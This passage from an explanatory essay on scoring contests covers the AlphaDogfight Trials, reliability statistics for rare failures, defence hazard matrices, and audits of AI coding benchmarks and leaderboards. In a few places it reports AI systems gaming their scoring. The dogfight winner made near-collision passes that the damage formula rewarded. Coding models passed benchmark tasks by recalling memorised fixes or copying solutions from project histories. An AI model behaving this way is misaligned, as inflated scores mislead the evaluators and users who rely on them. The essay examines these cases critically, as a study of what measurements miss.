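If k and d are unrelated, the correlation between M and U is

(variance of k − variance of d) / (variance of k + variance of d)

When companies differ more in skill than in how they divide their effort, measured and unmeasured performance are positively correlated, and the top scorer is probably a good design all round. The correlation is negative when companies are about equally skilled, because they then differ mainly in how they divide their effort. This suggests that choosing the top score is riskier among a few excellent finalists than among many uneven entrants, although having fewer entrants reduces the effect.

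The formula also compares the winner only with its rivals. If announcing the score leads every company to neglect the unmeasured quality, the average falls. Suppose it falls by half a standard deviation in a contest with ten entrants and a correlation of +0.5. The winner is then 0.77 standard deviations above the average entrant on that quality, but only 0.27 above what an average company would have built before the announcement.

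Choosing several winners weakens the effect. In the drone programme's first round, 11 of about 25 companies received orders. If their scores had followed a bell curve, those 11 would have averaged just under 0.9 standard deviations above the mean, less than half the figure for the top scorer alone. Luck also weakens the effect, because it makes the score less closely correlated with the unmeasured quality. If luck accounts for half the variance in scores, a correlation of −0.5 between the true level of the measured quality and the unmeasured quality becomes about −0.35 between the score and the unmeasured quality.

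To use the formula, a buyer has to estimate the correlation, which is hard for a quality nobody has measured. Past designs might provide some evidence if they have been in service long enough for their faults to appear. Assuming a bell curve is also optimistic where entrants may find loopholes, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result suggests.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In 2019 and 2020, eight teams wrote AI programs to fly simulated F-16 fighters against each other in a contest run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early military research. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator. The winning program flew in a way that could easily have destroyed a real aircraft.

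Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the rules. Their program, built at Lockheed Martin, finished second. An aircraft damaged its opponent by keeping it inside a narrow cone in front of its own nose, at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

(3000 − d) / 2500

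The rate was therefore 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and zero at 3,000 feet. Nothing closer than 500 feet counted. An aircraft lost when its "health" reached zero or when it dropped below 1,000 feet, which represented the ground. The fight was a draw if neither aircraft had lost after 300 seconds.

At the final event in August 2020, the teams first fought programs written by the laboratory and then each other. Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) reports that the first round counted for 20 per cent of the score and the second for 80 per cent. The best four teams went on to a knockout stage, and Heron Systems, a small company from Maryland, beat Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the final. Its program then beat a human pilot 5–0. The pilot, call sign Banger, was a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course and flew in a virtual-reality headset.

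*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' account, attributes Heron's success to aggressive and very accurate gun attacks from the front. The Center for Public Integrity reports that the program flew straight at its opponent while firing and turned away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. In training, pilots normally may not come within 500 feet of each other or attack head-on. The limit prevents accidents and also reflects a danger in combat, since a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris.

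The damage formula made this tactic attractive. On a head-on pass at constant speed, three quarters of the available damage came in the nearer half of the scoring zone, between 500 and 1,750 feet. Shots from closer than 500 feet scored nothing, but a program that kept firing until it reached that distance had almost no time left to turn. If both aircraft were flying at 500 miles per hour, they would cover the last 500 feet in about a third of a second.

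### How the trials scored collisions

Pope and colleagues describe only two ways to lose in the simulator, by gunfire or by breaking the altitude limit. Neither they nor DeMay and colleagues mention a penalty for colliding with the other aircraft. The full rules may have included one, but if so, it did not stop the winning program from making very close passes.

Lockheed Martin's team penalised one part of its program for getting too close to an opponent, but only when it was chasing from behind, where it risked flying past and losing the advantage. The parts that specialised in shooting had no such penalty and learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

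DARPA's programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, told Popular Science that many of the programs had flown into the ground in the first trial. The rules counted this as a loss. Lockheed Martin's team added a penalty for low flying, and the version it entered never lost by going too low in 300 practice fights. Teams could train their programs to avoid a danger that lost them points, but they had much less reason to train them to avoid near misses in the air if those carried no penalty.

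Luck probably had little to do with Heron's victory. If two equally good programs had fought 20 independent fights, each would have had only about a 0.6 per cent chance of winning 16 or more, although Pope and colleagues found that tiny rounding differences between computer chips could turn a win into a loss. The better explanation is that teams trained their programs on something close to the official score. Pope and colleagues designed the main rewards in the top layer of their program to resemble the damage formula, and trained it against imitations of their competitors.

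The case therefore fits the argument fairly well, but it doesn't establish a negative correlation. That would require comparing each of the eight programs' scores with how close it came to its opponents. How much the near misses matter is also debatable. The 500-foot limit is a training rule, and commanders might accept a greater risk of collision for a cheap uncrewed aircraft, but the same behaviour would be a serious hazard in a piloted F-16.

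### What the trials were for

DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) describes the trials as a way to bring more AI developers into a larger research programme, Air Combat Evolution. The organisers did not claim to be choosing a combat system. Javorsek said the goal was to earn the respect of fighter pilots, and that the program had beaten a human "in this limited environment". DeMay and colleagues add that the contest had no prize money and that the programs had unrealistically perfect information about their opponents' positions. Javorsek told The Next Web that the programs might have been exploiting "some weird digital artifact" of the simulation.

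The scoring has a good defence, since a simple rule let eight teams learn quickly and a strange winning tactic gave researchers something to study. That defence would be much weaker if anyone had treated the ranking as evidence that Heron's program was ready to fly. DARPA's acting deputy director, David Honey, came closer to that when he said the programme's tools were ready for weapons designers to use, though he was speaking of the tools in general, not Heron's program in particular.

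The winning program did contribute to later research. According to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, Shield AI bought Heron in 2021, and AI programs first flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022. Smithsonian magazine's *Does a Fighter Pilot Have to Be Human?* (2024) reports that engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot.

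A collision would now have killed people, because both aircraft had crews. The X-62A carried safety pilots who could switch off the AI, and Edwards Air Force Base reports that they never had to during the dogfights. Engineers introduced the manoeuvres gradually. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* describes defensive manoeuvres first, followed by encounters at 1,200 miles per hour with the aircraft less than half a mile apart. That description doesn't give the closest distance, so it doesn't show how much the behaviour had changed from the 100-foot passes in the simulator. The military did not announce which aircraft won, according to GZERO Media's *The military jet that acts alone*.

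## Rare failures and the size of a test

A buyer who suspects a hidden weakness can test for it directly. But if the weakness causes a failure once in 10,000 uses, a few hundred trials will probably show no failures whether or not it exists. Simple statistics show how much evidence a test without failures provides and how many trials would be enough. For the rarest failures, no buyer could run that many, so defence programmes rely on analysis and judgement instead.

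### What a clean test shows

Suppose a design fails in one use out of 1,000 on average. Its chance of getting through 1,000 trials without failing is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. A buyer who concluded from such a result that the design never fails would be wrong, and the result would not be unusual.

Testers therefore ask how high the failure rate could be before a clean result became surprising. If a design fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of no failures at all is

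(1 − p)ⁿ

By convention, a result is surprising if it had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a tester who runs 300 trials without a failure can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. After 3,000 such trials, the bound falls to about 0.1 per cent. Further trials without a failure keep lowering it, but never to zero.

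The 95 per cent confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, fewer than 5 per cent of such tests would show no failures. It doesn't mean that there is a 95 per cent chance the design's failure rate is below the bound, because that also depends on how plausible a low failure rate was before the test.

Very short tests show almost nothing about the failure rate. The approximation is poor for small n, but if a pistol is dropped five times without firing, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 45 per cent on its failure rate. The Houston police instructor's P320 fired in 4 of 30 drops, and a pistol with that failure rate would get through five similar drops without firing about half the time.

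### The pistol numbers

The same reasoning explains the figures in the Army's pistol competition. If stoppages happen at a constant rate, with an average of m rounds between them, the chance of firing r rounds without one is e^(−r/m). The Army wanted 90 per cent confidence, so the chance of a misleading clean run had to be no more than 0.10. Setting e^(−r/m) equal to 0.10 gives

r = m × ln 10 ≈ 2.303m

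Showing an MRBS of 2,000 therefore takes about 4,605 rounds with no stoppages. Firing 1,500 rounds with no stoppages shows an MRBS of only about 651 (1,500/2.303), which is the limit the Army calculated for the compact pistols after firing them.

A longer test can allow some stoppages. A pistol with an MRBS of exactly 2,000 would stop 6.25 times on average in 12,500 rounds. It would have about a 5 per cent chance of two stoppages or fewer, and about a 13 per cent chance of three or fewer. For 90 per cent confidence, that chance can be no more than 10 per cent, so the Army's 12,500-round test can allow at most two stoppages.

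| Stoppages in 12,500 rounds | Observed average | MRBS shown at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5,429 |
| 1 | 12,500 | 3,213 |
| 2 | 6,250 | 2,349 |
| 3 | 4,167 | 1,871 |

A test this strict often fails good designs. A pistol with a true MRBS of 5,000, well above the requirement, has only a 54 per cent chance of having two stoppages or fewer and passing. It would need a true MRBS of about 8,100 for an 80 per cent chance. The buyer can loosen the standard, but then more bad designs will pass. Only a longer test reduces both the risk of rejecting a good design and the risk of accepting a bad one.

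Averages based on very few events can also look more impressive than they are. DOT&E counted failures, which need a repair or a new part, separately from stoppages. In the 2017 trials with soldiers, the full-size XM17 averaged 38,247 rounds between failures, against a requirement of 5,000. But the soldiers had 120 stoppages, at one per 336 rounds, so they fired only about 40,000 rounds, and the average seems to rest on a single failure. One failure in 38,247 rounds shows, at 90 per cent confidence, only that the true average is at least about 9,800. That is still above the requirement, but by a much smaller margin.

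### Why ranking is harder than passing

A contest has to show which design is better, and this usually takes far more trials than showing that one design is good enough. Suppose two designs have failure rates p₁ and p₂. A standard approximation for the number of trials each design needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so testers would wrongly report a difference between two equal designs one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

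With failure rates of 1 and 2 per 1,000, the squared term is about 7.85, the sum in brackets is 0.002995, and the squared difference is 0.000001, so the test needs about 23,500 trials of each design, or 47,000 in all. At that size the better design would fail about 24 times and the worse one about 47 times.

By contrast, 1,500 trials without a failure are enough to show that one design fails less than 2 times in 1,000. That figure slightly understates what a pass/fail test needs, because the better design would get through 1,500 trials without a failure only 22 per cent of the time. A test that allows some failures and gives the better design an 80 per cent chance of passing needs about 10,000 trials. Ranking the designs still takes more than twice that many trials for each one.

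Distinguishing a pistol with an MRBS of 2,000 from one with an MRBS of 4,000 would take about 94,000 rounds of each design. With 12,500 rounds each, a pistol whose true stoppage rate was twice as high would still record fewer stoppages about one time in nine. So unless the gap was large, the higher stoppage rate that GAO noted for Sig Sauer's pistol could have been due to chance, which is a fair argument for giving both finalists the same rating.

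A test also needs more trials as failures become rarer. Distinguishing 1 failure per million trials from 2 per million would take about 23.5 million trials of each design. Contests therefore almost never rank designs by how often they fail catastrophically, and at best set a pass-fail requirement that all the finalists meet.

### Trials that share a cause

All these calculations assume that trials are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next. In the trials with soldiers, eight of the 132 shooters had most of the slide failures. Someone who catches the lever once will probably catch it again, so a hundred rounds from one shooter contain less information than one round from each of a hundred shooters.

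Survey statisticians have a formula for this loss. If each group contributes m trials, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 to 1, then n trials are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose 100 people fire 100 rounds each. If ρ is only 0.05, their 10,000 rounds are worth about 1,700. If ρ is 1, so that each person always or never has the problem, the rounds are worth 100. Asking the same people to fire more wouldn't help then. Had none of the 132 shooters shown a particular fault in grip, the rule of three would still have allowed about 2.3 per cent of all soldiers to have it.

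Pistols also differ from one another. DOT&E advised the Army to work with Sig Sauer to find out why the trigger mechanism varied in manufacture. The main first-phase test used five pistols. If a manufacturing fault affects only some pistols, finding all five sound is consistent with a faulty share as high as 45 per cent, however many rounds each one fires.

The number of rounds each pistol has fired also matters. Five pistols sharing 12,500 rounds fire an average of 2,500 each, a tenth of the 25,000-round service life the Army required. Double ejections became more frequent with use, so a constant stoppage rate was only a convenient assumption, and a test of lightly used pistols would probably make the design look more reliable than it was.

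Shared causes of failure matter most when engineers rely on backups. Suppose a weapon has two safeguards, and each fails one time in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail together one time in a million, and testers can check each safeguard's rate with about 3,000 trials without a failure. But if a single event, such as a power cut, disables both one time in 10,000, they fail together about a hundred times more often. Testing the safeguards separately would not reveal this unless the tests happened to include power cuts. To confirm the one-in-a-million rate directly, testers would need about three million trials of the two together without a joint failure.

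### The limits for very rare failures

Some systems must fail far less often than one time in a million. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) examined software that must not fail more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Software doesn't wear out, and its faults are present from the start, but the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably, so engineers can treat its failures as random events, much like stoppages.

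Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers should expect to wait for a single failure. At one failure per billion missions, the average time to failure is about 10 billion hours.

| Copies on test | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies. By the rule of three, a test with no failures would have to run three times as long as the table shows to give 95 per cent confidence.

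Butler and Finelli also considered two ways round the problem. One is a reliability growth model, which uses the record of past repairs to predict how reliable a program will be after the next one. In an experiment by other researchers, one program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after one repair to 0.08 per cent after six. They assumed that this trend would continue and found that the program would need 23 repairs to reach the required rate. Just finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of testing.

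The other is accelerated testing. If a system receives only one input a day in use and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 1.32 years. But a flight-control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testers have no idle time to skip. They must also check whether each answer is correct, which can take longer than running the input.

Butler and Finelli concluded that no statistical method could demonstrate such low rates in practice. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief and updates it as evidence arrives. An observer who begins by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, should put the chance of another t hours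 without one at

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting a million.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting point is unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. So they asked what someone would have to believe before a test to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the system had an even chance of surviving a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer had to put that chance at 45.8 per cent before the test. The test raised it by about four percentage points, so nearly all the confidence came from the prior belief.

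A company's good record with similar products and a long test without failures together justify more confidence than either does alone, though Littlewood and Strigini thought the improvement would be modest. A long service record helps more when a new design changes an old one only slightly and the parts interact in simple ways, but even then the change can introduce a new fault. They note that in some large programs, repairs eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

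Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper is sometimes cited for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they deny having set one, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. UK nuclear guidelines had used one in 10,000 as the best failure rate anyone could assume for safety-critical software. About 30,000 demands without a failure would support that figure at 95 per cent confidence, which may be feasible for software that engineers can run quickly on a simulator. They add that faster computers have made longer tests possible, but that longer tests give more weight to doubts about whether the test software feeds in realistic inputs and judges the answers correctly.

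Meanwhile, requirements have grown stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was allowed to fail at most once in 10 million demands. By 2011, the equivalent limit for a proposed British reactor was once in a billion.

### How defence programmes treat hazards they can't count

The US military's main method for such hazards is in the standard MIL-STD-882. The current edition, E, dates from 2012, and its first set of changes dates from 27 September 2023 (GlobalSpec, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1*, 2023). *MIL-STD-882E*, a Pentagon presentation by DeLuca and Vega (2024), links those changes to a plan for reducing harm to civilians. It also reports that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and might recommend an edition F.

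The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), edition E, sets out a process in which engineers look for hazards before anyone tries to count them. They draw up a preliminary list, then examine the parts, the whole system, and how people will operate and maintain it. A failure modes, effects and criticality analysis, like the one Sig Sauer wrote for its pistol, works forward from each possible failure to its effects. A fault tree starts from the harm, such as a pistol firing unintentionally, and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it.

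The engineers then give each hazard a severity category and a probability level. A hazard that could kill someone is categorised as catastrophic. The standard's matrix combines the two ratings into a risk level.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
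| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A further level, "eliminated", applies when the hazard no longer exists. In the standard's example figures, which Gill (2012) also explains in *MIL-STD-882E*, "remote" means a probability between one in a million and one in 1,000 over an item's life, and "improbable" generally means anything rarer. Demonstrating "improbable" by testing alone would take about three million lifetimes without a failure, so the label usually rests on an engineering argument. A programme needs formal approval to use its own definitions or matrix, according to slides from the Air Force (2014).

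Testing can support the argument if engineers choose the conditions well. Suppose one drop in 1,000 lands a pistol at a bad angle, and half of those drops make it fire. Testers dropping pistols at random would need about 6,000 drops for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one fire. If they knew the bad angle, five drops at that angle would give them a 97 per cent chance. This kind of worst-case test can find a rare failure in few drops because it makes the failure common. The Army's drop test, as DOT&E describes it, somewhat resembles a worst-case test, since the pistol that fired had its safety off.

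A worst-case test doesn't show how often the failure will happen in use, because that also depends on how often pistols land at the bad angle. Similarly, in an accelerated test, an engineer who heats a part to age it faster has to know how much time in service a day in the oven represents. The heat may also cause failures that would never occur at ordinary temperatures.

After engineers have reduced a risk as far as they reasonably can, an official has to accept what remains. The standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. Higher risks generally need a more senior official. Their acceptance makes someone answerable for the decision, but it doesn't make the risk estimate more accurate.

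### Expected loss and a limit on severity

Suppose an army is choosing between two trucks and will buy 1,000 of the one it picks. Truck A breaks down less often, but it has a fuel-line fault that engineers think will cause a fatal fire in one truck in 100,000 over its life. The army puts the loss from such a fire, including the crew's lives, at $50 million.

| | Truck A | Truck B |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns at $50,000 each | 200, costing $10 million | 240, costing $12 million |
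| Expected loss from fires | $0.5 million | None known |
| Total | $10.5 million | $12 million |

Expected loss is the sum of each harm multiplied by its probability, and by that measure A is better by $1.5 million. If the army instead sets a severity limit that requires every fatal hazard to be rarer than one in a million per truck, it must reject A unless the maker fixes the fuel line. Under the Pentagon's matrix, the fire is catastrophic in severity and remote in probability, so the risk is "serious", and a sufficiently senior official could still accept it.

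The main reason for the limit is that nobody knows the probability of a fire well. If it is above 4 in 100,000, the fires cost more than A saves on breakdowns, and B is the better truck. Testers would need about 75,000 truck lifetimes without a fire to rule that out at 95 per cent confidence, or 75 times the number of trucks the army is buying. If the army chooses A for its lower expected loss, it is trusting an estimate it could not check before buying.

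But a limit can also be too rigid. If breakdowns strand crews under enemy fire, B's 40 extra breakdowns might kill more people than a fire that will probably never happen. Applying the limit would then mean rejecting the safer truck. To apply it, someone also has to estimate whether the fire's probability is below one in a million.

The matrix avoids some false precision but loses information. It classes a fatal hazard with a probability of 9 in 10,000 and another with a probability of 2 in a million as "serious", although the expected losses for this fleet would be $45 million and $100,000.

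### Whether to use probabilities that nobody can measure

Some safety engineers object to putting probabilities on design faults at all. Littlewood and Strigini describe practitioners they respect who consider it infeasible and "a dangerous temptation for self-delusion". If someone enters a guess of "one in 100,000" in a table, others may treat it as a measurement. In a contest, the company that knows most about a fault may also have the most to gain from a low estimate.

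Civil aviation had taken a version of this position. Its software guidance set no numerical targets for errors, because no available method gave trustworthy results, and prescribed good engineering practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini replied that good practice does not guarantee a very low failure rate, and that choosing between practices still requires judging which makes accidents less likely. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

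For a buyer comparing scores, the best reply to the objection is that leaving out a hazard treats its probability as zero. If the army omits the fire because the estimate is unreliable, A's expected loss becomes $10 million, which assumes that a fire can't happen, and nobody who has seen the fuel line believes that. It is more honest to use a range. If the engineers think the probability is between one in a million and one in 10,000, the expected loss from fires is between $50,000 and $5 million, and the army can see that its choice depends on where in that range the true figure lies. Littlewood and Strigini recommend repeating a risk assessment in this way, with different values for the uncertain figure.

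The reply works only for a hazard that somebody has noticed. An engineer can estimate a range for the risk from a fuel line that rubs against the frame, but not if nobody has looked under the truck.

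## What benchmarks and leaderboards measure when AI systems are compared

Software is much easier to test repeatedly than a truck or a pistol because testing doesn't wear it out. OpenAI ran one of its models 64 times on the problems in a programming benchmark, and other researchers can give the same problems to new models next year. Benchmarks are good for easy, repeatable comparisons on the tasks they contain. How far a score applies beyond those tasks depends on the organisers' choices, from which tasks they pick to how they average the results.

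### From tasks to a ranking

SWE-bench Verified, a typical benchmark, contains 500 problems that OpenAI selected with the help of software engineers in 2024. Each problem comes from a fault that developers reported and repaired in one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the report and the old code, and must write a repair that passes tests it cannot see. The benchmark therefore measures only one part of programming skill, the ability to repair established Python projects.

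The organisers also decide how many attempts to allow and how to count them. Suppose model A always solves the same 60 per cent of the problems and never the rest, while model B has a 50 per cent chance of solving each one.

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average result of a single attempt | 60% | 50% |
| At least one success in five attempts | 60% | 97% |
| Five successes in five attempts | 60% | 3% |

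Someone who can easily check answers might prefer B, because one good answer in five is enough, but someone who plans to let the model work unsupervised should prefer A. Most benchmarks report the average of single attempts, which favours A but doesn't show how unpredictable B is.

How a benchmark is graded can matter as much. In AutomationBench-AA, a model works through office tasks in simulated business software and earns partial credit for each objective it completes. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs benchmarks, reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 68.5 per cent with partial credit but completed every objective without breaking a rule in only 41.6 per cent of the tasks.

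Organisers average each model's results and rank the models, often without checking whether the gaps are larger than chance would produce. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks that models attempt three times each, Astra scored 59.1 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.0. The 7.1-point gap is equivalent to fewer than five tasks. If the 66 tasks were a random sample and the two models' results were independent, the gap would have a standard error of 5 to 9 points, depending on how alike the three attempts at a task are. A different 66 tasks could therefore have reversed the order. Comparing the models task by task might give a firmer answer, since both attempted the same tasks.

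### Whether the tasks represent the skill

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and used keywords and an AI model to narrow them to 522. Then 29 experts checked which papers qualified and answered a fixed list of questions about each one.

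About 78 per cent of the papers defined the quality they claimed to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4 per cent gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

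A convenient source of tasks can mislead. In one of the review's examples, a benchmark might take its questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Such an exam would have numbers chosen to be easy to work with by hand, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

These figures describe what researchers wrote in their papers, and a benchmark may be sound even if its paper never defends it. Most papers had only one main reviewer, and agreement was moderate on the 46 that two people reviewed. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference, some of which are now among the most influential.

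### The SWE-bench audits

A benchmark with realistic tasks can still grade the answers badly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, in which at least six engineers reviewed each problem. The audit found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138, and most of the faulty problems had tests that were too strict. In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a model could fix the bug correctly and still fail.

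The 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which were those its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. Faulty problems are naturally more common in that group. The audit found about 82 of them, or 16.4 per cent of all 500 problems, and there may be more among the 362 that nobody audited. Selecting problems this way was good for finding tests that reject correct repairs but poor for finding tests that accept wrong ones, because a model can pass those with a wrong repair.

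The ranking is distorted when some models have seen the answers, but not when a test rejects everyone's correct repair, because that lowers every score by the same amount. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI, its developer, had judged almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning recalled release notes describing the feature the hidden tests required. With some prompting, OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of original repairs from memory. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, more than the best published score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent).

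OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro, which it then audited too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken (27.4 per cent of all public tasks), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). Neither group reviewed the tasks the filter had passed, so both counts could be too low.

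This time the filter covered successful attempts as well as failed ones, and the reviewers found some tests that accepted incomplete repairs. That helps explain how the best model had scored 80.3 per cent, when no model could have scored above 66 if all 249 broken tasks had been impossible. Some models had also been copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes, and Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for that reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

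OpenAI has an interest in how people judge these benchmarks because its models compete on them. But the audits were unflattering to OpenAI, since it had helped create SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 tests models on simple games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores well by using few moves compared with human players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results in two harnesses, at several settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

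| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations instead of losing their early parts. The best scores with the two setups, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort settings, but the gap is nearly as large when both use maximum effort.

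The harness also changes how much reasoning seems to matter. Going from low to maximum effort raised Astra's score by 45 points in the standard harness but made almost no difference in the adapter. The drone programme's rankings could not provide this kind of controlled comparison.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra's release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, worked each game out afresh on every turn because the harness discarded its reasoning. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

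ARC Prize says the standard harness is the fairer way to compare companies, and believes a truly general AI should be able to solve the games with it. OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings customers use. Both positions are reasonable, because the two organizations want to know different things. A company deciding whether to buy Astra will get the memory features too, so the adapter score is closer to the performance it will see. But if every developer uses its own adapter, a ranking compares complete products, and nobody can tell how much of a lead is due to the model.

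The serious mistake is to compare scores from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including The Next Web's own, set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside Sol's 7.8. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra got 62.7. Astra was still far ahead, but by 55 points instead of 92.

ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels. It also cautions that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world. It does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

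### Votes and private testing

Some leaderboards have no fixed tasks. On Chatbot Arena, which the organisation LMArena runs, anyone can type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. On the usual scale, if A's rating is R_A and B's is R_B, the chance that A wins a vote is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of votes, and a lead of 17 points means winning about 52 per cent. The criterion is people's preference, which may depend on an answer's tone or length as well as its accuracy.

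*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 2 million LMArena contests and found that LMArena let companies test unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they released. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it launched Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained about its treatment.

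Publishing the best of many scores tends to overstate performance, an effect called the optimizer's curse. If the scores of 27 equally good versions each had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues demonstrated the problem by submitting two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

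LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but leaderboard readers see ranks, and the noise was enough to move a model four places.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the advantage. In one passage of their paper, the researchers say their simulation showed a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions. In another, they say it showed about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena replied that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions would vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived.

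LMArena's answer deals well with luck, because new votes will gradually correct a lucky score, but less well with real differences between versions. A company that tests 27 versions can find the one voters like most, and new votes will confirm that preference. LMArena considers this a benefit, on the grounds that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. It is a benefit if voters' preferences match what users need, but the company may have passed over a more accurate or more cautious version.

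Singh and colleagues found some evidence that training on the leaderboard's data produces this kind of specialisation. As they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little improvement on other tasks. LMArena notes that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

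Access to that data was also unequal. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it. LMArena put the share of open models at 40.9 per cent and accused the researchers of understating it as 8.8 per cent. But the paper gives 8.9 per cent for fully open-source models and another 29.7 per cent for models that companies let anyone download. Together these make 38.6 per cent, which is close to LMArena's figure.

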